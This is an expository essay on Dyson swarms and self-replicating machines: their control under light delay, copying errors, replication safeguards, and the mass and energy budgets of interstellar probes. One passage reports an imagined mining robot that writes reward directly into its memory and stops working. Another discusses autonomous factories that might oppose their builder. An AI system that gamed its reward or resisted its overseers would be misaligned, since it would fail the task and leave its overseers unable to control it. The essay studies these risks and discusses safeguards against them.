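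| Rigid shell, as readers imagined Dyson's | 2,000 kg | Must stay centred on the star | A crack can bring down the whole shell |
| Complete orbiting swarm, as in the Mercury plan | 3.92 kg | Constant, because orbits cross | A dead unit becomes a high-speed missile |
| Hovering foil collectors | 0.78 g | Frequent small adjustments | A dead sheet can fall into the star |
| Six ring-edged reflectors | 2.6 g | None in the ideal model | Losing one opens a large gap |

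Hovering foil uses less material than orbiting collectors and fails more safely. A sheet at the Earth's distance that turned edge-on to the Sun would lose its support and fall into the Sun in about 65 days. If all the sheets hovered in a single layer, it would have nothing below to hit, but in a deep cloud it would fall through the inner sheets.

Foil sheets need closer attention, though. If sunlight changed by 0.1 per cent, roughly its variation over the Sun's eleven-year cycle, and the sheets didn't adjust, they would move about 20,000 kilometres in a month. Slightly heavier sheets could orbit slowly instead, but collisions could still shatter them unless sunlight supported at least 99.99 per cent of their weight. If it supported half, their orbital speed would fall by only about 30 per cent.

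Hovering sheets would also be easier to repair. They are nearly at rest relative to one another, so a maintenance robot can move between neighbours with little fuel. In an orbiting swarm, a robot can easily visit units in its own belt, but units in a steeply tilted belt may pass it at tens of kilometres a second. A few large reflectors would let robots reach most of the structure without flying, though replacing one would be a far larger job.

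## Controlling many machines and preventing copying errors

Nearly all of these structures need steering for as long as they exist, and the Mercury plan implies 42 quadrillion collectors if each covers a square kilometre. One mind might set the goals for all of them, but the speed of light limits how much of their daily operation it could also manage.

### Light delay and local decisions

Light takes 6.4 minutes to cross a swarm orbiting the Sun at Mercury's distance, so a question and its answer take nearly 13. Controllers on opposite sides could complete more than 3,000 exchanges a month, which is plenty for deciding where to mine or how many collectors to build. The delay is far too long for steering, because a collector travels about 18,000 kilometres along its orbit while one signal crosses the swarm.

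If a machine must respond to something within a time *t*, its controller can be no farther away than

*d* = *ct*/2

where *c* is the speed of light, because a report has to reach the controller and an order has to come back. The formula leaves no time for computing the answer. The times in this table are illustrative.

| Decision | Time available | Greatest distance to the controller |
|---|---|---|
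| Switching a 10-centimetre coil as a mass driver's load passes | 23.5 millionths of a second | 3.5 km |
| Stopping a digging robot before it hits an obstacle | 0.1 seconds | 15,000 km |
| Reacting to debris 1,000 km away that approaches at 50 km a second | 20 seconds | 3 million km |
| Dodging with the push of sunlight alone | 1 day | Anywhere in the swarm |
| Planning next month's production | Weeks | Anywhere in the swarm |

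A mass driver therefore needs its own controller, but in the swarm, a single controller with a reach of 3 million kilometres would have about 28 trillion one-square-kilometre collectors in range. Some 1,500 such controllers would cover the whole swarm. Collectors on steeply tilted orbits would cross a controller's region in a day or two, so neighbouring controllers would have to hand them over, as air traffic controllers do with aircraft.

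### Flocks, drone shows and satellites

The LessWrong commenter who objected to vast swarms expected the work of coordination to grow exponentially. Even if each of *n* machines had to coordinate with every other, the number of pairs would be *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which grows only with the square of *n*. If each machine coordinated with just *k* neighbours, the number would be *kn*/2, which grows in proportion to *n*. With 42 quadrillion collectors, there would be about 9 × 10³² pairs in the first case and, with twelve neighbours each, 2.5 × 10¹⁷ in the second.

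If a planner searches by brute force for the best joint plan, the number of plans to check grows exponentially with the number of machines. With only two choices per machine, 300 machines have more possible combinations than the observable universe has atoms. The planner can avoid that search by accepting a plan that is good but not necessarily the best.

Someone in the thread replied that flocks of birds and swarms of drones coordinate through local awareness. This is well supported for birds. Physicists who filmed starlings over Rome found that each bird responds to its nearest six or seven neighbours. The objector answered that flocks sometimes fly straight into the ground, and that Intel was still calling a 500-drone show groundbreaking in 2016.

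Drone shows are poor evidence for either side. A computer typically plans every path in advance and each drone follows its own, so the drones hardly coordinate with one another. The shows do demonstrate that central planning can handle large numbers in a controlled setting, since by 2024 a Chinese company had flown more than 10,000 drones from one computer. A 2014 experiment at Harvard is a better test of local control. In it, 1,024 small robots arranged themselves into shapes by exchanging signals only with nearby robots, although a shape took about twelve hours.

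Another participant asked how hard it is to coordinate the Earth's satellites, and the only answer was that there were fewer than 10,000 of them. SpaceX's Starlink fleet now gives some idea of the difficulty. SpaceX assigns the satellites their orbits in advance, and each satellite decides for itself when to dodge. The company reported about 25,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2023 and about 144,000 in the six months to May 2025, while the fleet less than doubled. It had also begun to dodge at much smaller risks, so the figures don't isolate the effect of fleet size. They still show that the work of coordinating with neighbours stays proportional to *n* only while the machines keep the same spacing. If a builder packs twice as many machines into the same space, each has twice as many close encounters.

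As the bird crashes suggest, a wrong turn spreads as easily as a right one when every member copies its neighbours. Messages also travel slowly over long distances if members contact only their neighbours. A message passed between kilometre-wide collectors needs about 180 million relays to reach the far side of the swarm. If each relay adds a thousandth of a second, the message takes about two days.

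A hierarchy of controllers avoids both the all-pairs problem and the slow relays. If each controller supervises a thousand others, six levels are enough for 42 quadrillion collectors. The lowest level handles steering, and only summaries travel to the top.

### Where the computing can sit

A builder could shorten the delays by packing its computing into one place, but a computer that uses power *P* and radiates it at temperature *T* needs a surface large enough to shed it all. For a sphere, the time light takes to cross is then at least

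*t* = (1/*c*) √(*P* / πσ*T*⁴)

where σ is the constant in the Stefan–Boltzmann law. Four times the power doubles the delay, and half the temperature quadruples it.

Sandberg examined such limits in a 1999 essay on planet-sized computers. One of his designs is a solid ball, 18,000 kilometres across and nearly twice the Earth's mass, made of diamond-like processors. Bradbury proposed a far larger computer, a set of nested shells around a star, which he named a Matrioshka brain after Russian dolls. Each shell runs on heat from the shell inside it, so the shells are colder further from the star.

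| Computer | Surface temperature | Power | Time for light to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg's solid ball | 300 K | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 0.06 seconds |
| Sphere using the Sun's whole output | 1,000 K | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | 2.6 minutes |
| Sphere using the Sun's whole output | 300 K | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | 29 minutes |
| Sphere using the Sun's whole output | 100 K | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | 4.3 hours |

At room temperature, the solid ball can use only about a billionth of the Sun's output, but its parts can exchange messages several times a second. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit is proportional to a computer's temperature, so one of the cold spheres, at 100 K, can erase up to ten times as many bits per joule as a sphere at 1,000 K, but it is also a hundred times as wide.

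A single layer of ideal engines radiating at 300 K could turn up to 95 per cent of the Sun's energy into useful work, so Bradbury's extra shells would help mainly if each engine worked well only over a narrow range of temperatures, or if the builder wanted very cold processors.

A star-powered mind must spread out to shed its heat, whether its processors sit in one continuous shell or in a quadrillion satellites. If each processing step takes a billionth of a second, a processor could complete 60 million steps while a signal crossed the solid ball, and nearly 400 billion while a signal crossed a swarm at Mercury's distance. Such a swarm could pursue one plan, but its regions would do most of their thinking separately.

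### Sagan and Newman's warning

Separate minds are a greater worry if they can also multiply. According to *More Recent Developments*, the physicist Frank Tipler argued in 1980 that any species able to communicate between stars would eventually develop a "self-replicating universal constructor". Because nobody has seen such probes, Tipler concluded that no other intelligent species exists. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a wise civilisation would never build them. Their reason, according to Wiley (2011) in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, was that a mutation might lead the probes to destroy their makers, or to escape every limit on reproduction and turn the galaxy into copies of themselves. Centauri Dreams notes that Sagan and Newman assumed much faster replication than Tipler had.

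Tipler had already conceded that mutation was dangerous, but he argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and build in restrictions that stop any mutated copy from working. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough. A checksum is a short number computed from the whole set of instructions, and it almost always changes if the instructions do.

Wiley also estimates that exploring the galaxy would take about 100 billion copying events, roughly one per star, compared with about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a human lifetime. If the risk per copy were the same, the whole project would be 100,000 times less likely to produce a cancer than one person's body.

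The comparison with the human body is less reassuring for a planetary builder that uses small machines, because it must make many more copies. Every machine except the seed is made by copying, so a fleet with a thousandth of Mercury's mass needs 660 trillion copies if each machine weighs 500 tons, which is a fifteenth of the number of cell divisions in a human lifetime. If each machine weighs a kilogram, the fleet needs 33,000 times as many copies as a body has cell divisions. Since about two in five people develop cancer at some point, kilogram machines that copied no more safely than cells would produce thousands of lines that replicate out of control.

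Some writers worry more about predatory probes than cancerous ones. Wiley describes an argument by Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand that mutant probes would hunt the others for material and halt their spread. He replies that the prey would be hard to catch because they would be leaving for new stars at full speed. Machines on Mercury could not escape this way, and they would be a better source of material than rock because their material is already refined. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) recommends keeping a probe's search for resources independent of its ability to recognise its own kind, so that one mutation is less likely to alter both.

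Natural selection would have little time to work during construction. Suppose a mutation appears in one machine halfway through 60 doublings and makes it copy itself 10 per cent faster than the rest. By the end, its descendants make up only about one machine in 130 million. If it copies twice as fast, its descendants become as numerous as all the other machines. Small gains in speed therefore hardly matter, but a mutation that removes a slow safety check could. The danger continues after construction, because any lineage that fails to stop copying could consume the finished swarm for material.

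### Errors in the machinery

In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2016) argues that machines which cut, weld and solder parts for their successors can fail even if their software never changes. Cells face the same problem. They make proteins with ribosomes, which are partly made of protein, so ribosomes make parts for the next ribosomes. If the ribosomes are too inaccurate, each generation is worse than the last until production collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe.

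His toy model gives the quality of the *n*th generation as

*S*(*n*) = *q*ⁿ

and the time it needs to copy itself as

*T*(*n*) = *k* / (*S*(*n*) − *S*_d)

where *q* is the share of quality that survives each copy, *S*_d the level at which copying fails and *k* a constant that sets the pace. With a loss of 5 per cent per copy and failure at 10 per cent quality, the line dies out after 45 generations. In Kowald's example, the probes never get more than 225 light years from home.

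With these figures, a builder on Mercury would fail too. A 100-ton seed needs about 61 doublings to finish but would stall at about five millionths of the planet's mass. A 30-gram seed needs 83 but would stall at about 500 million tons. To finish, the 100-ton seed must lose less than 3.7 per cent of its quality per copy, and the 30-gram seed less than 2.7 per cent. Small seeds therefore need somewhat more accurate copying, because they go through more generations.

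The model assumes that every copy is worse than its parent. Biologists found that this depends on how strongly faults in one generation cause faults in the next, and a simplified version of their result is

*e*ₙ₊₁ = *a* + *be*ₙ

where *e*ₙ is the share of faulty parts in generation *n*, *a* the share of new faults in each copy and *b* the strength of inheritance. Suppose *a* is 1 per cent. If *b* is 0.5, the share of faulty parts settles at 2 per cent and stays there for ever. If *b* is 1.1, every part is faulty after about 25 generations.

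Kowald accepts that a builder could stay on the safe side of this threshold, as living cells do, but claims that nobody would bother. Inspection takes time and equipment, mortal builders care less about distant stars than near ones, and lower standards allow faster copying. This argument about motives depends on his assumption that the builders live at most a few thousand years.

Alex Ellery, an engineer who works on self-replicating machines for the Moon, has answered Kowald twice. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022), Ellery treats the problem as an accumulation of mutations and proposes error-correcting codes. That misses Kowald's point, because the codes protect instructions and the errors Kowald describes are in the hardware. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), Ellery adds that precise measurement and calibration could keep the manufacturing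 accurate.

The later answer is stronger because a machine doesn't have to take its standards from the machine that built it. It can measure lengths against the wavelength of a laser, which is the same in every generation. Nineteenth-century engineers also made very flat plates without a flat original, by grinding three rough ones against each other in turn. Both methods reduce *b*, but they don't prove that a complete factory could stay below the threshold, and nobody has yet built such a factory to test this.

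### Errors in the instructions

Stored instructions are much easier to protect. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, give the chance of copying a text without any error as

*F* = *e*^(−*RL*)

where *R* is the error rate per symbol and *L* the length of the text. They put the typical error rate in spacecraft communications at one bit in a million. DNA does better, with about one error per hundred million bases.

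Suppose a machine's instructions take up 10 billion bits, a little over a gigabyte, and copying gets one bit in a million wrong. Each copy then has about 10,000 new errors. If the machine stores three versions of the instructions and settles every bit by majority vote before using or copying it, an error survives only when two versions are wrong at the same place. The error rate *p* falls to about 3*p*². With five versions, the number Ellery and Eiben suggest, it falls to about 10*p*³.

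| Storage | Errors per copy | Errors after 60 generations | Errors after 80 generations | Chance of a perfect text after 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One version, no checking | 10,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | Practically none |
| Three versions with a vote | 0.03 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 9% |
| Five versions with a vote | 0.0000001 | 0.000006 | 0.000008 | 99.999% |

These figures apply to a single line of descent if the versions fail independently. A fleet of 660 trillion machines would still contain about 66 million with a new error. A checksum can find nearly all of those errors. A random error has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of passing a 256-bit checksum, so even a fleet of microscopic machines would probably never miss one. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Nature abhors an immutable replicator usually* also concludes that deep enough codes could prevent errors until the end of the universe with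 little overhead.

The machine that checks for copying errors can itself fail or be built with a fault. *Self-Replicating Strands that Self-Assemble into User-Specified Meshes* describes a simulation whose designers tried to suppress mutation but could not remove every source of error, because the simulated parts moved freely in continuous space and could join wrongly. In real factories, matching physical parts is likely to be harder than matching bits.

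Inspection is most efficient at the start. If a fault appears in one machine at the tenth doubling, about a thousandth of the final fleet will inherit it, while a fault that appears in the last doubling affects a single machine. The first twenty doublings produce only about a million machines, so a builder could test each of them, and have older machines test the newer ones, with far less work than examining the whole fleet.

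A faithful copy can still change its behavior if it learns. A reader of Centauri Dreams posted an essay by David Eubanks about an imaginary asteroid-mining robot that upgrades itself to earn more internal reward. It eventually discovers how to write the reward directly into its own memory and stops mining. Ellery and Eiben would prevent such changes by fixing the weights of the robots' neural networks, though they admit that the robots need some adjustment for manufacturing variations.

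Identical programs can also compete if their goals refer to the machine that runs them. Two copies that both aim to get the swarm finished have no conflict, but if each aims to get the most power for itself, they are rivals even though every bit matches. A checksum would not reveal the problem, so the builder has to avoid it when writing the goals.

### Machines that need instructions from outside

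A builder can go further and leave the instructions out of the machines. Freitas and Merkle describe a broadcast architecture, in which a central source sends commands step by step and each machine carries them out without storing a description of itself. The commands guide a remote-controlled arm as it assembles a second arm, and then both arms follow the same commands to build two more. Changing the commands makes all the arms build something else.

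Cells work similarly. The nucleus sends out chemical copies of its instructions, and up to ten million ribosomes follow them. Freitas and Merkle list three advantages of the design: the replicating part can be smaller and simpler, the owner can quickly switch it to a new product, and it is inherently safer because a machine cut off from the signal can't reproduce.

Broadcasting instructions to a trillion machines takes no more resources than broadcasting them to a thousand, but it suits only machines that all do the same thing, such as molecular assemblers with a uniform supply of parts. It doesn't suit excavators in uneven rock. Freitas and Merkle expect concrete commands, such as a single movement of an arm, to be safer than abstract ones, such as an order to build a furnace. However, because of light delay, a machine on the far side of the swarm that waited for a reply after every one-second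 movement would work at less than a seven-hundredth of its normal speed. Concrete commands are practical within a factory or across Mercury, but distant machines need abstract orders and enough intelligence to interpret them.

An owner can also keep control of the machines by withholding a material they need to copy themselves. Ellery and Eiben's lunar machines need sodium and chlorine from Earth and metals such as tungsten and cobalt from a central mine on the Moon, so stopping either supply would stop replication. They point out that withholding salt would not work on Mars. It would not work on Mercury either, where the MESSENGER spacecraft found both sodium and chlorine in the surface. Even if a restricted ingredient made up only a millionth of a fleet with a thousandth of Mercury's mass, the owner would have to distribute 330 billion tons of it, whereas a coded permission to copy has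 no mass.

Self-copying machines can also limit their reproduction without central control. Ellery and Eiben suggest a counter that stops a line after a set number of generations, with several versions of the counter stored and a majority vote deciding between them. The limit has to be exact, since setting it nine generations too high allows 512 times as many machines as intended. A biologist who commented on Centauri Dreams described how bacteria release a chemical signal and change their rate of reproduction as it builds up. Another reader answered that cancers and some viruses escape such limits.

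### One point of failure or a quadrillion

Freitas and Merkle consider local control more robust, more adaptable and easier to scale up, but think a single source of control is probably safer for artificial replicators. The comparison depends on whether a faulty machine can reproduce. Suppose each controller has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year. A single controller will almost certainly survive the year, but if it fails, the whole fleet is lost. With a million separate controllers, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one fails, but each failure affects only a millionth of the fleet, so the average loss is the same in both cases.

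That balance holds only if faults don't spread. If a faulty controller can build copies of itself, a small failure can grow into a total one, and with a million controllers, there are a million chances for this to start. Independent control is therefore much safer for machines that dig, steer or make repairs than for machines that copy themselves.

A builder can divide authority in the same way, letting machines act on their own in everything except replication, which would require signed permission from three of five central computers in different places. If each computer had a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted, the chance that three were corrupted at once would be about one in 100,000. If each had a 1 per cent chance of being out of service, the chance that breakdowns would block all permissions would be equally small. Both figures assume that the computers fail independently, with no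 shared flaw in their software.

Ellery and Eiben reject the most cautious design, in which one central plant makes every machine, because it gives up exponential growth. They also doubt that a builder could safely let its machines learn or evolve within limits, and warn that partial control is worse than none if it creates an illusion of safety.

### How the owner's aims change the choice

A builder in a hurry should skip copying checks only if it needs a small fleet. Kowald argues that haste favours loose standards, but his own formula gives the opposite result over 60 generations. Suppose unchecked copying loses 1 per cent of quality each time, while checking prevents the loss but makes every copy take 10 per cent longer. Unchecked machines are faster for about the first eighteen generations. After that, accumulated faults slow them more than checking would, and 61 generations take 88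 times as long as the first copy, compared with 67 times for the checked machines.

A builder that expects an attack has reason to scatter several complete factories and let each continue alone if contact fails, because an enemy could destroy or impersonate a single control centre. Ellery adds that whoever expands first gets resources without competition, which makes self-replication attractive despite its dangers. In his view, almost every motive, from reconnaissance to insurance against disaster, favours building self-replicating machines. He argues that Sagan and Newman's fear of them would have to restrain every civilisation.

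A builder that cares most about keeping its goals intact has to weigh the same measures differently, because a factory that can continue alone after an attack can also continue alone after its goals have changed. A superintelligence would have special reason to worry about this, since the intelligence that lets a distant factory manage alone might also let it oppose its builder. Wiley tests such fears by asking whether anyone can imagine brilliant and wise human explorers turning into a cancer. This comparison makes an accidental cancer among highly intelligent probes seem less likely, but it does little to rule out deliberate disagreement, since brilliant people have often rebelled against those who sent them out.

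Allowing only large units to replicate reduces this risk without giving up small machines. *Approaches to limiting self-replication* proposes robots in which many tiny manipulators make parts for a few larger ones, so that nothing smaller than the whole robot can reproduce. The same principle could apply to entire factories. If only factories of a million tons could copy themselves, a fleet with a thousandth of Mercury's mass would need about 330 billion copying events, a thirty-thousandth of the number of cell divisions in one human lifetime. The factories could still build any number of small diggers and repair robots that could not copy themselves.

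## Small and large probes for reaching other stars

A probe that will copy itself at another star must first travel there, and every extra kilogram takes more energy to send. A factory on Mercury can be as heavy as its builder likes because it never has to leave. Making each probe lighter also reduces the total mass of the fleet, since the number of probes depends on the number of destinations. Dividing the machinery on Mercury into smaller units would not reduce its total mass, which depends on the job.

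### Launching and braking

A probe of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has the kinetic energy

*E* = (γ − 1)*mc*², where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

and *c* is the speed of light. At 80 per cent of light speed this comes to 6 × 10¹⁶ joules per kilogram, nearly seven billion times what it takes to lift a kilogram off Mercury.

A probe that means to mine at its destination also has to stop. If it brakes with a rocket, it must carry fuel, and more fuel to slow that fuel down. The relativistic rocket equation gives the change of speed as

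Δ*v* = *c* tanh[(*u*/*c*) ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)]

where *u* is the effective exhaust speed, *m*₀ the mass before braking and *m*₁ the mass left afterwards. Solving it for the starting mass gives

*m*₀ = *m*₁ exp[(*c*/*u*) artanh(Δ*v*/*c*)]

*Eternity in six hours* applies this to a 30-gram replicator that uses nuclear fusion to slow down from 80 per cent of light speed. Fusion turns less than 0.4 per cent of the fuel's mass into energy, which gives an exhaust speed of 8.43 per cent of light speed after allowing for tanks and engines. The inverse hyperbolic tangent of 0.8 is 1.099, and dividing by 0.0843 gives about 13, so the starting mass is *e*¹³, or roughly 450,000, times the final mass. With its fuel, the probe weighs 13.6 tons, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 15.

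| Braking engine | From 50% of light speed | From 80% | From 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antimatter | 79 grams | 208 grams | 3.2 kg |
| Fusion | 20 kg | 13.6 tons | 1.3 billion tons |
| Fission | 31 tons | 32 million tons | 1.5 times Jupiter's mass |

Small changes in the engine greatly change the mass. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) uses a fusion exhaust speed of 11.9 per cent of light speed, which would reduce the 13.6 tons to about 300 kilograms.

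Armstrong and Sandberg then calculate the energy needed to send two such probes to every galaxy they could reach. At 80 per cent of light speed, that is about 760 million galaxies. The launches take 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules, about three quarters of Mercury's binding energy. If a Dyson swarm turns a third of the Sun's light into power and the launchers waste half of that, this takes six hours of the Sun's output. With 500-ton replicators, it takes 11,400 years. The time increases by the same factor as the probe's mass, about 17 million, because the extra mass needed for braking is proportional to the payload.

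The case for a tiny payload is strong only if the builder wants to travel at a large fraction of light speed. To brake from 10 per cent of light speed, the same fusion engine needs a starting mass only 3.3 times the final one. A builder could then send a 500-ton replicator to each of 100 billion stars in our own galaxy using about two weeks of the Sun's energy output, assuming the same losses. Sending 30-gram replicators would take less than a tenth of a second of that output, but a builder that already had a swarm could easily supply the larger amount.

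### Where 500 tons and 30 grams come from

The upper figure comes from *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980), which enlarges Daedalus, a fusion starship designed by members of the British Interplanetary Society. As Centauri Dreams' *Via Nanotechnology to the Stars* (2005) points out, researchers at the time considered machines that build machines only on a large scale. Freitas's ship weighs 10.7 million tons with its fuel. Its first stage burns for four years to reach about 12 per cent of light speed. After coasting for 43 years, the remaining 107,000-ton craft turns round and brakes, leaving a 1,000-ton payload near Barnard's star.

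The seed makes up 443 tons of that payload, and repair robots and a power supply bring the total to about 500 tons. The payload lands on a small moon of a giant planet, where the seed grows over 500 years into a factory of 346,000 tons. The factory needs another 500 years to build one new ship. Armstrong and Sandberg treat 500 tons as an upper limit because Freitas's assumptions were so cautious. Rational Animations give the same mass for NASA's lunar factory, probably because they confused the two designs.

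Much of the factory's size is due to the ship it has to build. It must process about 108,000 kilograms of rock for each kilogram of the new ship's structure, compared with 45 kilograms for NASA's lunar factory. Two thirds of that rock is needed for molybdenum, because the ship contains 64,000 tons of it. If the engines could be made of another metal, the factory could be much smaller.

Armstrong and Sandberg base their 30-gram figure on comparisons with nature rather than on such a design. The smallest seeds weigh a millionth of a gram, and the smallest acorn weighs about a gram. They describe an acorn as essentially a solar-powered machine that builds a giant factory for making more acorns. Their replicator would land on an asteroid, crawl like a centipede to position its first solar collectors, and draw minerals from the rock as roots do. Its data would weigh only a few grams, since DNA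 can store about 10²¹ bits per gram. They conclude that 30 grams "does not seem unreasonable" for the replicator, including its computer and manipulator arms.

This is weak evidence, because an acorn falls into soil with water and air around it and doesn't have to smelt metal, while the replicator would need to fit the beginnings of a metal industry into the mass of a mouse. The data estimate is the strongest part of the argument, but it shows only that the instructions would fit, not that the tools would.

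The engine also has to be tiny. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the probe burns its own tanks and engines as it brakes, until only the replicator is left. When the fusion probe has slowed to about 6 per cent of light speed, it weighs 60 grams. The replicator accounts for half of that, so a working fusion engine and its remaining fuel can weigh only 30 grams. A fission engine would fail much sooner, because the probe would shrink to 50 kilograms, the critical mass of bare uranium-235, while still travelling at 29 per cent of light speed. Neutron reflectors can lower that limit, but not to a few grams. A magnetic sail, which brakes against the galaxy's magnetic field, would avoid the problem, but Armstrong and Sandberg leave sails out to keep their assumptions cautious.

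A builder could choose a heavier replicator that still weighs much less than 500 tons. If each replicator weighed 100 kilograms, the fusion launches to every reachable galaxy would use about two years and four months of the Sun's energy output.

### Dust and spare probes

At these speeds a grain of dust can destroy a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive an impact as energetic as a grenade blast, about 800 kilojoules. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing one and a half billionths of a gram has that much energy. The number of probes a builder must launch so that one can be expected to arrive is

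*R* = exp(*dA*ρ)

where *d* is the distance, *A* the probe's cross-section and ρ the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. The product *dA*ρ is the average number of dangerous grains in a probe's path. For the farthest galaxies a probe can reach at 99 per cent of light speed, *R* is about 31, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 40. At 50 or 80 per cent it is below 2, so they send two.

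The number of probes needed per arrival grows exponentially with the average number of dangerous grains in the path. With one grain, a builder needs three probes. With ten it needs 22,000, and with fifty about 5 × 10²¹. Sandberg concludes that a route is usually either safe enough for a few probes, which can then be large, or so dangerous that the builder needs vast numbers of probes that each take as few resources as possible to build. Armstrong and Sandberg count their assumptions about dust among their weakest. With ten times as much dust, a builder would need more than 700 trillion probes instead of 31.

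Their figures also assume a cross-section of one square centimetre, even for the 15-ton probe. At the density of water, that probe would have to be a needle 150 kilometres long. If it were a ball 3 metres across, it would meet more than 20,000 dangerous grains on its way to the farthest galaxies within its range, so no number of spares would be enough.

But a 15-ton ball should survive an impact with much more energy than a grenade's. Sandberg's later paper sets the limit at the energy that would break all of a probe's chemical bonds, about 66 megajoules per kilogram for diamond. With that limit and the same dust, the ball would meet only about 0.2 fatal grains on average. If it could survive only a hundredth of that energy, the builder would need around 9,000 probes per arrival. For probes of the same shape and material, the number of fatal grains falls slowly as mass rises, in proportion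 to *m* to the power of −1/6, because the energy a probe can absorb grows faster than its cross-section. Dust alone therefore gives heavy probes a slight advantage, although a builder that has to send many spares has more reason to limit the resources used for each one.

### The large equipment at home

The 30-gram replicator can travel so light because it uses its own fusion engine only to brake. If it also had to accelerate with that engine, the factor of 450,000 would apply twice, and the ship would weigh about six million tons. Armstrong and Sandberg avoid this by using fixed launchers such as coilguns, which work like mass drivers and draw their power from the Dyson swarm.

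The launchers would be enormous. At a constant acceleration *a*, felt by the probe, the track has a length of

*L* = (γ − 1)*c*²/*a*

At a thousand times the Earth's gravity, a track that accelerated probes to 80 per cent of light speed would be 41 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun and would reach past Neptune. At a million times the Earth's gravity, it would still be 6 million kilometres long. Small probes can use a shorter track because the stress in an accelerating body grows with its length, so shorter probes can withstand higher accelerations. Lasers or particle beams could replace the track, but they would need very wide transmitters to keep a beam on a distant probe.

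Launching everything in six hours would also mean launching 70,000 probes a second. On tracks 6 million kilometres long, each launch would take 41 seconds, so nearly three million probes would be accelerating at any moment. The six hours are best read as an amount of energy. If the launches were spread over a year, the rate would be 48 a second.

All the fusion probes together would weigh 23 billion tons, about a seven-billionth of the mass of the collectors that power them. Armstrong and Sandberg expect each probe to build similar equipment on arrival, including a new swarm of collectors, and then launch probes to the other stars in its galaxy.

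A builder in a race may have reason to gather more resources before it launches. Sandberg describes two groups that want to reach a place 200 light years away. The first has 80 per cent of a planetary system's resources, launches at once at 83 per cent of light speed and arrives after about 240 years. The second can reach only 55 per cent of light speed and would need about 360 years. If it first takes over nearby systems and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. It wins only if it spends between seven and 40 years gathering resources. This assumes that the second group can convert captured matter into energy and use it almost immediately.

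### When travel sets the pace

The fastest copiers in the galaxy would still have to wait for their probes to arrive. Freitas and Merkle note that a population can't spread faster than its members can move. If copying takes no time, the number of occupied systems after a time *t* is at most

*N* = (4/3)π*nV*³*t*³

where *n* is the number of suitable systems per unit of volume and *V* the speed of travel. Growth is then cubic instead of exponential. Ellery puts the local density at about 0.004 stars per cubic light year. At 10 per cent of light speed, probes could therefore reach about 17 stars in a century and 17,000 in a thousand years, however quickly they copied themselves.

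Probes that copy themselves slowly don't meet this limit at first, because there are more stars within range than probes to send. In Freitas and Merkle's example, the probes travel at the same speed but take 500 years to copy themselves. If the number of probes doubles every 500 years, it catches up with the number of stars in range after about 12,500 years, and from then on travel speed limits how fast the probes spread.

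Suppose probes move from star to star in hops of 10 light years at 10 per cent of light speed and copy themselves at each stop.

| Copying time | Time per hop | Time to cross 100,000 light years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years, as in Freitas's design | 1,100 years | 11 million years |
| 10 years | 110 years | 1.1 million years |
| 1 year | 101 years | 1.01 million years |
| 1 day | 100 years | 1 million years |

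Cutting the copying time from a thousand years to ten makes the expansion ten times faster, but cutting it from a year to a day shortens the expansion by only 1 per cent. Doubling the travel speed would shorten it by nearly half. Ellery expects copying to take a few years at most, so travel also accounts for most of the roughly one million years he estimates. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, copying matters even less because probes fly straight to their final targets, which takes only two or three generations.

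Slow travel makes a light seed more attractive. A 30-gram seed needs 24 more doublings than a 500-ton one to grow to the same size. If each doubling takes a month, the light seed starts work two years later, a small delay compared with a journey of 100 years.

### Three other designs

The lightest of the other designs never lands. Osmanov (2019), in *On the interstellar Von Neumann micro self-reproducing probes*, imagines microscopic machines that fly through clouds of interstellar gas and build copies from the atoms they hit. For a sphere of radius *r*, the mass to be copied grows with *r*³ and the area that collects gas only with *r*², so the copying time rises in proportion to *r*:

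τ = 4ξρ*r* / (3β*m*₀*nc*)

Here ρ is the density of the building material, ξ the share of the sphere it fills, β the speed as a fraction of light speed, *m*₀ the mass of a gas atom and *n* the number of atoms per unit volume. A larger probe would have to land on a rocky planet to find enough material, which Osmanov considers less efficient because of the extra manoeuvring.

Osmanov's first paper put the best probe size at 0.07 micrometres. His second, *On a spectral pattern of the Von-Neumann probes* (2020), corrected some of the earlier numbers and gave much larger sizes, 0.13 millimetres for a gas cloud and 0.25 millimetres for the whole galaxy. At these sizes, the probes' total radiation would equal the output of the Sun or of the galaxy by the time they had crossed the region. The sizes therefore reflect how much energy Osmanov assumes the owners have, and are little help in judging what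 size of machine works best.

The population he predicts is impossible. Starting with 100 probes in a cloud about 6.5 light years across, he expects around 10⁵⁰ after 650 years. If each were 0.13 millimetres in size, together they would weigh about 18 million times as much as all the gas in the cloud. He also takes the density of his probes from graphene, which is pure carbon, but counts the hydrogen they collect as building material. Ellery's list of abundances puts carbon at only about 0.6 per cent of hydrogen by mass. If carbon were the limit, a probe of 0.1 millimetres would take about 540 years to copy itself instead of 3.4, or about one copy per crossing. Smaller probes would still copy themselves faster, so small size would remain an advantage under his formula.

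In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein base their design on what engineers can build now or soon. Their probe weighs less than 100 kilograms, uses 3D printers to make about 70 per cent of its own mass, and carries the microchips and other microelectronics it can't make. They want a small probe because copying it takes less manufacturing equipment. Some metal printers weigh under 20 kilograms, but those for solar cells and electronics weigh over 100, more than the entire probe. They estimate that copying would be worthwhile for missions with more than about a dozen probes.

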